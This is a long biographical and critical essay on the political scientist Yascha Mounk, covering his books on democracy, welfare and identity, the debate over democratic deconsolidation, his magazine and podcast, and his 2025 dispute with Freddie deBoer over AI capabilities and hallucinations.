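# Yascha Mounk's career, books and writing on artificial intelligence

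## From Cambridge to The People vs. Democracy, up to 2018

Yascha Mounk is a German-American political scientist, born in Munich in 1982, who writes on the crisis of liberal democracy. He is a Professor of the Practice of International Affairs at Johns Hopkins University, with appointments, according to his website, in the School of Advanced International Studies and the SNF Agora Institute. He founded the online magazine Persuasion and hosts the podcast The Good Fight. Since 2025 he has also written on artificial intelligence, which now comes up in his conversations about politics. For example, *Can Liberalism Offer Gen Z a Grand Purpose?* (2026), a panel he recorded with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and two other guests, included discussion of AI's effect on liberal culture.

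### Education and first books

Mounk trained first as a historian. His academic CV, Mounk (2015), lists a BA in history at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2000 to 2003, and an MPhil there in political thought and intellectual history in 2004–05. After visiting years at Columbia and at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris, he began a doctorate in government at Harvard in 2007 and finished in 2015. The political philosopher Michael Sandel chaired his dissertation committee, and Mounk had earlier taught for Sandel's course on justice. Harvard then employed Mounk as a lecturer. New America, a Washington think tank, had made him a fellow in 2014. The World Economic Forum's profile *Yascha Mounk* lists him as still at Harvard, and also as a senior fellow at New America and an executive director at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's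 policy organisation.

His first book, *Stranger in My Own Country* (2014), combines a memoir of growing up Jewish in Munich with a history of how Germans have treated Jews since 1945. Mounk describes open hostility and the strained friendliness of people who could not treat a Jew as an ordinary fellow citizen. Both made him feel like a foreigner in the country where he was born.

Mounk had joined Germany's Social Democratic Party as a teenager, but he resigned in July 2015 in an open letter to its chairman, Sigmar Gabriel. He objected to the party's support for the hard terms that Greece's creditors demanded in the debt crisis, its passivity when Russia annexed Crimea, and the poor help that German institutions gave refugees. He was writing from the pro-European left and regarded nationalism as a relic to overcome, a view he later changed.

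*The Age of Responsibility: Luck, Choice, and the Welfare State* grew out of Mounk's dissertation. Harvard University Press published the first edition in 2017, and some bibliographies give 2019 because they list the paperback. The author note in the manuscript of *The Signs of Democratic Deconsolidation* (Foa and Mounk, 2017), an article he wrote with the political scientist Roberto Foa, announced the book for spring 2017.

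The book starts from a change in what politicians mean by responsibility. In the postwar decades they mostly meant a duty to other people, but from the 1980s they increasingly meant answering for oneself. In this newer sense, people who fall into need through bad choices have a weaker claim on public help than people who were unlucky. Mounk traces this idea in laws such as the American welfare reform of 1996 and the German labour-market reforms of the early 2000s, which tied benefits more closely to the recipient's conduct. ICDS's speaker biography *Yascha Mounk* describes the thesis as a "growing obsession" with individual responsibility that has transformed Western welfare states.

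He finds the same idea among philosophers. Luck egalitarians hold that a just society compensates people for bad luck but not for bad choices, so they too must sort the needy by fault. Much of the left replies that poor people are not responsible for their situation, since upbringing and circumstance shape what anyone chooses. Mounk objects that this reply leaves in place the rule that only the blameless deserve help, and that it describes the poor as people without agency. He proposes a positive conception of responsibility instead. People want to direct their own lives and take on obligations to others, and he thinks a welfare state should equip them to do so even when their past decisions contributed to their need.

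### The deconsolidation debate

Mounk's dissertation dealt with what states owe their citizens, but he had also begun to study whether citizens still supported their system of government. Trust in particular governments had fallen, but most political scientists thought support for democracy itself was secure, and they assumed that a rich country that had "consolidated" its democracy would keep it. *The Democratic Disconnect* (Foa and Mounk, 2016) tested that support using the 1995 to 2014 rounds of the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to national samples in many countries.

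Their best-known figure comes from a survey in which respondents rated, from 1 to 10, how important it was to them to live in a democratically governed country. Foa and Mounk counted only those who chose 10 as finding democracy "essential". In the United States, 72 percent of people born before the Second World War chose 10, compared with about 30 percent of those born since 1980. In the Netherlands, the shares were 55 percent and about a third.

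Between 1995 and 2011, the share of Americans who approved of army rule rose from one in sixteen to one in six. Approval of a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections rose from 24 to 32 percent, and approval of letting experts decide instead of the government rose from 36 to 49 percent. The share of Americans in their late teens and early twenties who called democracy a bad system for their country rose from 16 percent in 1995 to 24 percent in 2011. Among young Europeans, it rose from 8 to 13 percent.

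*The Signs of Deconsolidation* (Foa and Mounk, 2017) used these findings to define democratic deconsolidation. A democracy is deconsolidating when a large minority of its citizens stops believing in democratic values, becomes open to authoritarian rule and begins to vote for parties that flout basic democratic rules. Because this can happen while elections are still fair, Foa and Mounk offered deconsolidation as an earlier warning than indices such as Freedom House's, which rate how free a country is now.

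Foa and Mounk used Venezuela and Poland as test cases. In 1995, three years before Hugo Chávez won the presidency, 22.5 percent of Venezuelans preferred authoritarian government and 81.3 percent said they would welcome a strongman. In Poland, 15.7 percent thought democracy a bad system in 2005 and 16.6 percent in 2012, and after 2015 the Law and Justice government moved against the constitutional court and the public broadcaster. These figures show a high level of discontent before those events, but they are weak evidence of a decline in support for democracy, since the Venezuelan series starts only in 1995 and the Polish change is less than one point. Foa and Mounk themselves wrote that the idea needed a more systematic test.

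Much of the debate that followed was about why young people answer differently from old ones. An age effect wears off as people grow older, a cohort effect stays with a generation for life, and a period effect changes everyone's views at the same time. Foa and Mounk saw a cohort effect, which implies that support will keep falling as older citizens die. Ronald Inglehart, a leading figure in research on values, replied in the same issue of the Journal of Democracy with *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016). He agreed that faith in democracy had eroded but read the data as largely an American period effect.

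In 2017 the journal put three longer critiques on its website. Voeten (2017), in the *Online Exchange on “Democratic Deconsolidation”*, pointed out that the word "essential" does not occur in the famous question and that surveys had asked it too rarely to show a trend. Counting only answers of 10 also groups people who answered 9 with those who answered 1. Voeten had already written in *No, people really aren’t turning away from democracy* (2016) that a widely shared New York Times graph of the figures exaggerated the gap between generations.

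For his own test, Voeten fixed the groups of countries in advance and followed their average answers over about two decades. In the consolidated democracies, support for democracy and for its alternatives stayed flat, and people under 35 held much the same views as people that age had in the mid-1990s. The United States was an exception, but the evidence there came from a single survey, in which only 19 respondents under 35 had called army rule "very good". Voeten also looked at confidence in Congress, for which American data go back to the 1970s, and found that older people had become more cynical than younger people.

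Norris (2017), in the same exchange, compared 24 prosperous democracies. Approval of a democratic system declined with later birth years in 12 of them and did not decline significantly in the other 12. On the importance question, 18 of the 24 showed a decline, which supports Foa and Mounk. But they had written that a similar pattern appeared "across all longstanding democracies", and Germany, Italy and Spain were among the exceptions. Norris suspected that young people might become more supportive of democracy as they aged. She also observed that populist parties drew their voters disproportionately from older people.

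Alexander and Welzel (2017) argued that the decline was real but negligible. Average support in seven democracies had fallen from 81 to 77 percent since the mid-1990s, and year of birth explained less than one percent of the variation between people. They also examined what kind of democracy people had in mind, sorting its supporters by their tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Illiberal supporters outnumbered liberal ones by 36 to 25 percent in the oldest cohort, but liberal supporters led by 45 to 15 percent in the youngest. So democracy was mainly losing the supporters whose idea of it was least liberal. Liberal views on sexual norms do not obviously imply liberal views on politics, and Alexander and Welzel defend the link with a comparison of 69 countries. Where liberal supporters are more numerous, the public also ties democracy more closely to free elections, equal rights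 and civil liberties.

In their reply, Foa and Mounk (2017) argued that Norris's result supported their case. Consolidation theory had ruled out such a decline in any established democracy, they argued, so a decline in half of them, including the United States and Britain, was reason enough to revise it. They added that in most countries people aged 15 to 24 had turned against democracy faster than people over 65. They left open why some countries had avoided the decline. The trend might prove temporary, the steadier countries might have shared economic growth more widely or faced less strain from immigration, or they might be at an earlier stage of the same process. This is a sound argument against a law of democratic stability, but it does not support the wider impression the first articles had given, that a whole Western generation was losing its attachment to democracy.

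Later surveys support the American part of the thesis better than the European part. Foa and Mounk's follow-up, *Democratic Deconsolidation in Developed Democracies, 1995-2018*, added data from 2017 and found only "a mild form" of deconsolidation, though in a significant number of countries. In most of Europe, stated preference for a democratic system rose over the following years, while Italians, Slovaks and Spaniards became somewhat more favorable to a strong leader.

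The clearest evidence on the United States comes from *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* by Claassen and Magalhães (2023), who note that comparable work on Europe had found little or no cohort effect. They combined twelve national surveys from 1995 to 2019 and used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. More than 80 percent of Americans born before or during the Second World War were likely to agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, against fewer than 70 percent of those born in the 1970s and 1980s. They found little sign that people become more supportive of democracy as they age, which is evidence against Norris's reading of the American gap. Each cohort born after the 1940s was less supportive than the one before it, so millennials did not stand out. Howe (2017) had already noticed a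 similar pattern in the original figures, where the share calling democracy absolutely important fell by about ten points with each cohort.

The age gap in support for democracy remains wide. In a US survey by the Kettering Foundation and Gallup, 80 percent of people aged 65 and over agreed that democracy is the best form of government, but only 53 percent of those aged 18 to 29 did, The Fulcrum reports. The survey questioned 20,338 adults in July and August 2025 (Whitehead 2026, *What's Driving Discontent?*), so chance cannot explain a difference of this size. But a single survey cannot show whether the difference is due to people's age or their generation. In *Americans' pride in democracy, by generation*, Levine interprets trends in the long-running General Social Survey as a sign that such age differences are fairly typical and that people change their views over a lifetime.

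### The People vs. Democracy

*The People vs. Democracy* (2018) put the survey findings into a larger argument. Asked in The Commonwealth (2018) about the book's paradoxical title, Mounk pointed to the cohort figures and said people were starting "to fall out of love" with the democratic system. The book's central idea is older than his articles with Foa. His CV lists a March 2015 talk called "The Rise of Illiberal Democracy and the Allure of Undemocratic Liberalism".

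Mounk defines liberal democracy as a combination of two elements. The democratic element consists of elected institutions that turn popular views into public policy, and the liberal element consists of the rule of law and individual rights, which also protect unpopular minorities. For decades the two occurred together so reliably in the West that many people took them for one thing, but Mounk argues that they are now separating.

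In an illiberal democracy, an elected government carries out what the majority wants, or what it says the majority wants, without secure rights for individuals and minorities. Mounk's main European examples were Hungary and Poland. Under undemocratic liberalism, rights are secure but voters have little say, because central banks, courts, regulators, trade treaties and European Union institutions settle many questions, and donors and lobbyists influence much of the rest. Each form strengthens the other, because voters who feel shut out turn to populists, and alarmed elites respond by moving more decisions out of voters' reach. Mounk sees no simple cure for undemocratic liberalism. His article *The Undemocratic Dilemma* (2018) warns that handing power back to voters could leave governments less able to deal with pressing problems.

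To explain the split, Mounk identifies three conditions that kept liberal democracy stable after 1945 but no longer hold. The first was that publishers and broadcasters controlled mass communication and could keep extreme views and false rumours at the margins, until social media gave outsiders nearly the same reach as insiders. Mounk also sees a benefit in this change, since the same tools help dissidents under dictatorships. The second condition was rising living standards. By his account, those of a typical American household doubled between 1935 and 1960, doubled again by 1985 and have hardly moved since, so citizens who once put up with politicians because life kept improving no longer have that reason to do so.

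The last condition concerns identity. Most European democracies took shape in countries with one dominant ethnic group, and the United States had a racial hierarchy. Immigration and demands for equality have unsettled both arrangements, and part of the old majority resists the change. Mounk said on German television in February 2018 that his native Germany was attempting a historically unique experiment by turning a mono-ethnic democracy into a multi-ethnic one.

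His remedies follow from the causes. On the economy, he wants the rich and large companies to pay the taxes they now avoid, cities to build more housing, and welfare benefits to depend less on having a traditional job. To restore what he calls civic faith, he asks politicians to curb the influence of money and schools to teach the achievements of liberal democracy along with its injustices.

In February 2018 Mounk told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that he no longer saw nationalism as something to leave behind. He now argued for an "inclusive nationalism" that would count every citizen as a full member of the nation, whatever their origin or religion. He reasons that if liberals abandon national feeling, its aggressive form will win by default. He supports both strict enforcement of equal rights for minorities and the state's right to control its borders. Three years after he left the Social Democrats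 over Greece and refugees, this was a considerable concession to voters whom populists had been courting, though he did not accept the populists' view of who belongs to the nation.

Jan-Werner Müller, the political theorist on whom Foa and Mounk draw for their account of populism, had raised a serious objection to the term "illiberal democracy" in *What Is Populism?* (2016). Free speech, free assembly and a plural press are liberal rights, but elections also depend on them, because voters cannot choose properly among parties that cannot organise or be heard. A government that attacks these rights therefore damages democracy as well as liberalism. Müller warns that calling the result an illiberal democracy lets a leader such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán keep the title of democrat, which he wants.

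Mounk defends his view by arguing that populists often do express what many voters want, and that opponents who deny this will misunderstand their appeal. He accepts that an illiberal democracy tends to decay, because a government unchecked by independent courts and media can soon ignore the voters too. That concession brings him close to Müller, at least on countries where institutions have already been badly weakened. In Hungary's election of April 2018, a month after the book appeared, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that voters had a wide choice of parties, but that media bias and the ruling party's use of state resources prevented its rivals from competing on equal terms.

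## Persuasion, The Good Fight and two more books, 2017 to 2024

Mounk released the first episode of his podcast, *The Good Fight*, on 24 January 2017, four days after Donald Trump's inauguration and the year before *The People vs. Democracy* came out. In his notes to the series, he describes its purpose as finding "the ideas, policies and strategies that can beat authoritarian populism". According to the first episode's notes, which Play Podcasts reproduces, he warned listeners not to underestimate Trump and talked to Vanessa Williamson of the Brookings Institution about "everyday democracy". In the second episode, he set out the best case for the Trump years and asked Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy, how to build a coalition that could defeat authoritarian populists.

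The online magazine Slate carried the podcast in its early years. Slate's episode list, *Recently in The Good Fight Podcast*, includes Francis Fukuyama on why democracy might end in America, a case for breaking up monopolies and a conservative's case for abolishing the Republican Party. In March 2019 the guest was Tony Blair, whose institute Mounk had worked for.

The podcast now has two main formats. In the long interviews, which usually last about an hour, Mounk mostly just asks questions. The Good Fight Club is a panel on the week's news, with regulars such as Fukuyama, the political scientist Ivan Krastev and the commentator Mona Charen. Play Podcasts lists 107 episodes for 2025, about two a week. The podcast's topics now extend well beyond populism. Of twelve episodes that Persuasion's *The Good Fight with Yascha Mounk* lists for late September and October 2025, three were Club panels.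 The interviews included Quentin Skinner on the idea of liberty, Justin Marozzi on slavery in the Islamic world, Oren Harman on metamorphosis in animals and David Bau on how AI works.

Mounk was still a lecturer at Harvard when the podcast began. By April 2019 he had moved to Johns Hopkins. A Canadian parliamentary record, Mounk (2019), lists him as an associate professor in the university's School of Advanced International Studies, a graduate school of foreign affairs in Washington, and as a senior fellow at its Agora Institute, which studies democracy. He has since become Professor of the Practice of International Affairs. American universities give "of the practice" titles, usually without tenure, to people whose standing rests partly on work outside academic research.

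### Persuasion

In the summer of 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Mounk turned to what he saw as a loss of liberal principle among populism's opponents. He had just written in The Atlantic about people punished at work for offences they had not committed, including a San Diego utility worker whom a stranger accused of making a white-power hand sign. In June, James Bennet, the New York Times opinion editor, resigned after staff protested against an article by Senator Tom Cotton calling for troops to put down riots. Mounk saw the resignation as a sign that major institutions no longer protected open debate.

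He launched Persuasion at the start of July. In its manifesto, *The Courage of Our Convictions*, he called the populist right the primary threat to liberal democracy. But he wrote that free speech and due process were losing support on much of the left, and he partly blamed liberals like himself. He thought they lacked convincing answers to lasting inequalities of race and class, and that many of them belonged to an establishment people had good reason to resent. He wrote that members would defend free speech "against all its enemies" and try to persuade opponents without mocking or trolling them.

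In a second essay five days later, Mounk explained why this required a new organisation. He reported that many writers and think-tank staff had told him privately that they could no longer write in their own voices. He proposed to copy movements that had built "counter-establishment institutions" when they could not control the existing ones. According to Democracy Digest's *Persuasion*, the initial plan was for a newsletter from Mounk every two weeks, guest articles, a podcast, live events and book clubs.

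Persuasion is a registered non-profit that publishes on the newsletter platform Substack. Readers can subscribe free or pay for the full archive and events, which the directory Sidestack lists at $10 a month or $100 a year. Persuasion had 50,000 subscribers by March 2024 (Mounk, 2024) and 130,000 in 174 countries by July 2026. Persuasion (2026) acknowledges that only a small fraction of them pay. The magazine also seeks donations and foundation grants, and the John Templeton Foundation has supported a series on liberalism as a way of life.

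Part of the growth came in 2024, when Persuasion joined with American Purpose, a magazine that Fukuyama founded in 2020. American Purpose continues within Persuasion as a separate newsletter, with a column by Larry Diamond, and Fukuyama has a column and podcast there. The contributing writers now include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the linguist John McWhorter, the philosopher Joseph Heath and the journalist Cathy Young. Persuasion publishes articles, episodes or events six days a week.

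A week after the launch, Alex Shephard criticised the project in The New Republic. He thought that a magazine supposedly devoted to free inquiry was really about "cancel culture", a problem that in his view affected elites more than anyone else. He considered the protest at the Times itself an exercise of free speech, since employees had argued that Cotton's article endangered their Black colleagues and had won the argument. He thought demanding due process for an editor was in poor taste while people were marching because victims of police violence had received none. He also warned that Mounk came close to treating the left as being as dangerous as the right while Trump was president.

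On that last point, Mounk clearly puts the populist right first in his manifesto. Shephard's complaint about evidence was better founded. He granted that Mounk's cases of unjust dismissal were concerning, but a few cases cannot show how common such dismissals are, and the manifesto offered no other evidence. He was also right about the first articles. Even the first guest essay, in which the journalist Zaid Jilani proposed that American employers should need a just cause to dismiss anyone, dealt with people targeted by online mobs. Yet Jilani's proposal would have protected warehouse staff as well as columnists, which fits poorly with the charge that Persuasion was a club for elites. The later magazine regularly covers elections, authoritarian governments and AI, and is much broader than the one Shephard reviewed.

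### The Great Experiment

Mounk's next book grew out of his 2018 television remark about Germany's "experiment". Far-right websites took the word as an admission that elites were running a secret plan to replace the population. In *The Great Experiment* (2022), he explains that he used the word because no earlier society had shown how to make a democracy work when its citizens come from many ethnic and religious groups and all have equal standing, not because anyone had designed the change.

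He gives two reasons why this is hard. The first is that people form groups easily and favour their own. In the 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and found that the boys gave more money to members of their own group, whose identities they did not know. The second is that democracy can make this tendency more dangerous. Numbers decide who governs in a democracy, so a majority may fear becoming a minority, whereas an emperor's subjects have little power to lose when a new group settles among them. Many democracies held up as models avoided the difficulty by keeping outsiders from citizenship, as ancient Athens did, or by denying rights to part of the population.

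Mounk describes several ways diverse societies fail. Where no state is strong enough to keep order, groups may fight or live in fear of each other. Elsewhere, one group dominates the rest, as white Americans did under slavery and segregation. The dominant group can be a minority, as in apartheid South Africa. In a third kind of failure, groups share power but remain separate. Lebanon divided its high offices among religious communities to keep the peace. Mounk thinks this made citizens depend on the leaders of their own community and gave them little reason to build a common politics. The country fell into civil war in 1975.

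The Lebanese case matters for Mounk's positive proposal because it is evidence against treating a country as a federation of communities. He wants the state to protect individuals from persecution by the majority and from coercion by their own group, for example when a family or congregation tries to stop someone from leaving. He rejects the "melting pot", in which newcomers give up their old culture, and the "salad bowl", in which cultures exist side by side with little contact. He instead uses the image of a public park that everyone may enter. Visitors may keep to their friends or join strangers, but a good park is laid out to make it easy for people to meet if they want to.

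His hope that such meetings will reduce prejudice is based on research that began with the psychologist Gordon Allport in the 1950s. Allport argued that contact between groups works best when people meet as equals, pursue a shared goal, have to cooperate and have the support of those in authority. A sports team or an army unit fits these demanding conditions better than a park, where strangers can pass each other for years without any common task. Mounk's image of the park therefore illustrates the freedom he wants better than it explains how a society would become less divided.

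His optimism depends more on what has already happened. Children of immigrants to the United States move up in income about as fast as they did a century ago. The share of American newlyweds with a spouse of another race or ethnicity rose from 3 percent in 1967 to 17 percent in 2015, according to the Pew Research Center. Mounk also disputes the forecast that the United States will soon have a "majority-minority" population divided into two blocs. That forecast counts many children of mixed couples as non-white however they see themselves, and it assumes that non-white voters will stay politically united.

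The 2024 election supported Mounk's view on voting. Pew's survey of confirmed voters put Trump's share of the Hispanic vote at 48 percent, up from 36 percent in 2020. This shift made politics less divided by race, but integration does not guarantee the defeat of populism. The shift helped a politician Mounk regards as an authoritarian populist, so it did not strengthen liberal democracy as he understands it.

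A critical reviewer in The New Republic saw the book's main contribution as linking Mounk's interest in failing democracies to his campaign against identity politics. That is a fair description of where his work was heading, but less so of the book, much of which is about domination by majorities. Identity politics became the main subject only in his next book.

### The Identity Trap

*The Identity Trap* (2023) is a history and criticism of what Mounk calls the identity synthesis, a set of ideas that puts race, gender and sexual orientation at the centre of politics. He avoids "woke" because the word has become mainly an insult. He looks for the origin of these ideas in three academic traditions, and rejects the common right-wing theory that they are a form of Marxism with race in place of class.

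Mounk begins with postmodernism, especially Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who distrusted claims to neutral truth and held that power works through the categories in which people think and speak. Foucault offered no political programme, but Edward Said, a founder of postcolonial studies, put his method to political use in *Orientalism* (1978), which argued that Western writing about the East had helped to justify ruling it. Another postcolonial scholar, Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, faced the problem of how oppressed people could organise if group identities were artificial, as postmodernists thought. She suggested that they might act as if those identities were real, a tactic known as strategic essentialism.

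The third source is critical race theory, which began among American legal scholars. Derrick Bell fought school segregation as a civil rights lawyer but came to doubt that integration served Black children, and eventually concluded that racism was permanent in American life. Kimberlé Crenshaw coined "intersectionality" in 1989 to show that courts that treated race and sex discrimination separately could miss discrimination against Black women. Mounk accepts that insight but objects to later versions, in which people from different groups can never properly understand each other, or an activist for one cause must accept the positions of every other cause.

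A review in The New Republic highlights two parts of Mounk's account of how these ideas spread beyond universities. First, social media spread simplified versions in the early 2010s, and graduates took them into newspapers, charities and companies, in what Mounk calls a "short march through the institutions". Then Trump's election in 2016 made many progressives reluctant to criticise their own side. By the time of Ibram X. Kendi's and Robin DiAngelo's bestsellers on racism, the ideas had reached a mass readership but lost most of their original philosophical caution.

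Mounk defends universal values and neutral rules. In an interview with the Illiberalism Studies Program at George Washington University, he says his opponents see such values as "merely fig leaves" for domination. He answers that American abolitionists appealed to the claim that all people are born free, and the civil rights movement to the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The argument "you claim that I am equal, yet you discriminate against me" is hard to refute, but it works only if both sides accept the principle of equality. He therefore sees the country's failures as a reason to apply its principles more fully.

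One of his policy cases concerns the allocation of scarce Covid vaccines. In November 2020 an advisory committee to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) considered who should get them after health workers and nursing-home residents. CDC staff favoured essential workers ahead of older people, although their own modelling suggested that this order would lead to between 0.5 and 6.5 percent more deaths. The staff also scored each option on ethical grounds, including its effect on health inequities, and marked down the older group because racial minorities were under-represented in it.

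Mounk regards this as a clear example of the harm group-conscious policy can do, because officials were prepared to let more people die to improve the distribution of vaccines between groups. He adds that the policy might have failed even by its own standards. The risk of dying rose so steeply with age that vaccinating young Black workers before elderly Black people could have increased deaths among Black people too.

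The objection has force, since the staff did weigh a group's racial make-up against expected deaths. But there was also a case for essential workers that had nothing to do with race, because they could not stay at home and vaccinating them might have slowed the spread of the virus. The difference in deaths at the low end of the range was also too small for a rough model to establish. After public criticism, the committee changed course in December and put people aged 75 and over in the next group, together with frontline workers. The case is therefore good evidence that such reasoning had reached a federal agency, but weaker evidence that it controlled the agency's final recommendation.

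Felix Haas praised the book in World Literature Today for tracing the ideology's origins and for its clear liberal critique, which he preferred to other authors' more personal attacks. Zoe Williams complained in The Guardian that Mounk examined the "trap" without its context. The New Republic's reviewer raised a related objection, asking why graduates did not carry these ideas into institutions in the 1990s, given that Foucault published *Discipline and Punish* in 1975 and Crenshaw's term dates from 1989.

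Trump cannot be the whole answer, because the change began before he ran for office. In a 2021 study of 27 million American news and opinion articles, David Rozado and colleagues found that words denoting prejudice had become much more frequent during the 2010s. The rise started before 2015 and then appeared to accelerate. This timing fits Mounk's sequence of social media first and Trump second, but it fits a rival explanation equally well. From 2014, phones and social media also spread videos of police killings, such as Eric Garner's, and people who had never heard of Foucault could conclude from them that neutral laws were not protecting Black Americans.

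The two explanations are compatible, since events can draw people to ideas that universities have already developed. Mounk's history explains well where activists and institutions got their vocabulary. It offers much less evidence that the theories caused the movement, and his remedy depends partly on whether they did. If people turned to the identity synthesis because of injustices they could see, better arguments for universalism will win few of them back unless the injustices also diminish. Mounk partly accepts this when he asks liberals to live up to their principles, but he devotes far more of the book to the ideas than to the conditions that made them attractive.

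### Changes in 2024

The Atlantic ended its relationship with Mounk in February 2024 after a woman accused him of rape, The Washington Post reported. Mounk said the allegation was untrue.

In November 2023, Mounk discussed identity and democracy on *Conversations with Sergei Guriev*, a podcast from Sciences Po in Paris. The podcast announced him as an associate professor at the university's School of International Affairs from spring 2024. He took up a visiting professorship there in September 2024 and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2025.

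In July 2024 he also opened his own Substack, in partnership with Persuasion, for a weekly column and an expanded podcast. In *My New Substack*, Mounk justified the move by pointing to the press's failure to report President Joe Biden's mental decline before the televised debate that June. He argued that journalists lived in the same few cities and feared the disapproval of colleagues and readers, and that many sincerely came to believe that worries about Biden were misinformation. He did not think that most had conspired to hide the decline. He expected a writer paid directly by subscribers to have less reason to conform. Such a writer does have less reason to fear colleagues, but depends even more on pleasing readers, and Mounk had listed the fear of upsetting readers among the causes of the failure.

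## The 2025 essay on AI denialism and the reply to it

Mounk has written about AI since at least January 2025, six months after he opened his own Substack. In *15 Observations About Artificial Intelligence*, which RealClearBooks linked to on 30 January, he complained that many of his friends still thought AI was "all hype". He called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. In the version published by Persuasion, he said he had recently used AI to find a dim sum restaurant and to translate his articles and podcast transcripts into French and German.

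Mounk made a much larger claim that summer in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, a response to an essay that Jia Tolentino published in The New Yorker in May 2025. His essay had appeared by the week of August 4, when members of The Motte, a discussion forum, quoted it in their weekly *Culture War Roundup*.

Mounk begins by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. He argues that anyone who saw the first factories in the north of England could tell that they would transform society, and that AI is at least as important. He thinks it could free people from hard labour and end material scarcity if they use it well, but could bring mass poverty, war or pestilence, or even "make obsolete the human race", if they use it badly. In his view, respected newspapers and magazines are failing to take this seriously, which he calls AI denialism.

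Mounk's opening example was Tolentino, who had called AI "frankly gross", listed its biases, its errors and the loneliness of frequent users, and acknowledged that she had never used ChatGPT. He compared her to a 19th-century priest who denounces the railways and is proud of never having ridden on one. The comparison is only partly fair. Someone who has never tried a chatbot is badly placed to judge its abilities, but Tolentino was objecting largely to AI's effects on people, which she could learn about from research. One contributor to the *Culture War Roundup* also pointed out that her essay was mostly about feeling detached from reality online, and that Mounk had used it as a starting point for his own argument.

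The press was covering AI. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* counts more than a dozen New Yorker essays on generative AI between April and July. Mounk criticized the quality of the coverage, though he granted that The New York Times and NPR had published some smart assessments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar complaint about politics, writing in a post quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had "completely abdicated" its part in debating humanity's long-range future.

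The essayist Freddie deBoer saw the press in the opposite way. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he wrote that even the stodgiest publications were full of overheated claims about AI, yet believers still acted as if nobody was listening. Neither he nor Mounk counted articles, so their disagreement about the coverage rests on examples. DeBoer placed himself with Tolentino among the people Mounk was attacking, but he did not accept that they were denying anything. He accused Mounk of treating his own certainty and frustration as proof.

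### Competence and errors

The two men were arguing about large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Mounk thinks the crudest denialists are those who call these systems incompetent. He writes that AI now rivals all but the most gifted humans in most fields, and lists translation, chess, poetry, teaching, coding, illustration and medical diagnosis.

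Mounk admits that when he asks a chatbot for a quotation he half remembers and it cannot find the real one, it makes up a convincing fake. This is usually called a hallucination, a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. Mounk thinks it absurd to dismiss so many abilities because of a few failures. He retells a joke about a man at the circus who watches an acrobat cross a high wire on a unicycle while juggling torches and playing the violin, and complains that the acrobat is no Paganini.

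deBoer replies that almost nobody says language models can do nothing. He disputes how well they do the things on Mounk's list. Nobody had tested AI teaching at the necessary scale, he writes, programmers complained about its code, machine translation kept failing in real conversations, and its poetry was derivative. On the evidence he is right, because Mounk cites no test for most of the list.

deBoer's main objection concerns errors. It took him ten minutes to make ChatGPT hallucinate. He asked about an old television show after mixing up two of its contestants, and ChatGPT confirmed his false memory, although a quick search for the cast would have corrected it. Users cannot predict when this will happen, and the false answer sounds as confident as a true one. They therefore have to check everything, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. For a split-second medical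 decision or a major stock trade, deBoer considers the risk intolerable. The problem, he writes, is that hallucination happens at all, whatever its rate.

That last step goes too far. Doctors and traders make mistakes too, but hospitals and banks still employ them and use checks that suit the stakes. The error rate matters, and so does the effort needed to find the errors. deBoer's argument is strong for a lawyer, who has to look up every case that a chatbot cites, but much weaker for a programmer, who can often run the code to see whether it works.

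Since the two essays appeared, AI has become far better at work that a computer can check. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

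This makes much of what deBoer said about programming out of date. In a footnote, he had described a plausible future in which code assistants would be limited to editing existing code. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, who says he has never written a line of code, reports that AI has built him whole apps and websites, including a voice-controlled teleprompter that he used to film a version of the essay. But a horizon at which models fail half the time does not show that people can leave them unsupervised, so deBoer's point about checking still holds.

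The evidence on hallucination is also closer to deBoer's view than to Mounk's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and records how often they guess on those they cannot answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still seldom be wrong.

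Mounk presented invented quotations as a quirk of a few specific tasks, but AI models may guess on any factual question they cannot answer. DeBoer also claimed that hallucinations get worse as models become more powerful. The large differences in hallucination rates between leading models released around the same time do not support that claim. They suggest that the rate depends a good deal on how a company trains its model and how readily it lets the model decline to answer.

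### The stochastic parrot

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means random, or based on probabilities. In their account, a language model puts words together according to how they tend to combine in its training text, without understanding what they mean.

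Mounk accepts that language models predict the next word, but he denies that this makes their abilities less important. He argues that if a chatbot can do in seconds what used to take skilled people weeks, it will change the world regardless of how it works. He adds that human thought may also depend on matching patterns, in which case the way the models work would make them more like us.

He illustrates this with chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov was shaken when the machine passed up a tempting tactical gain that he sensed would weaken its position. Deep Blue did this by calculating huge numbers of possible sequences of moves. A language model instead uses the games in its training data to predict which move "feels right", and Mounk thinks this is closer to how Kasparov plays.

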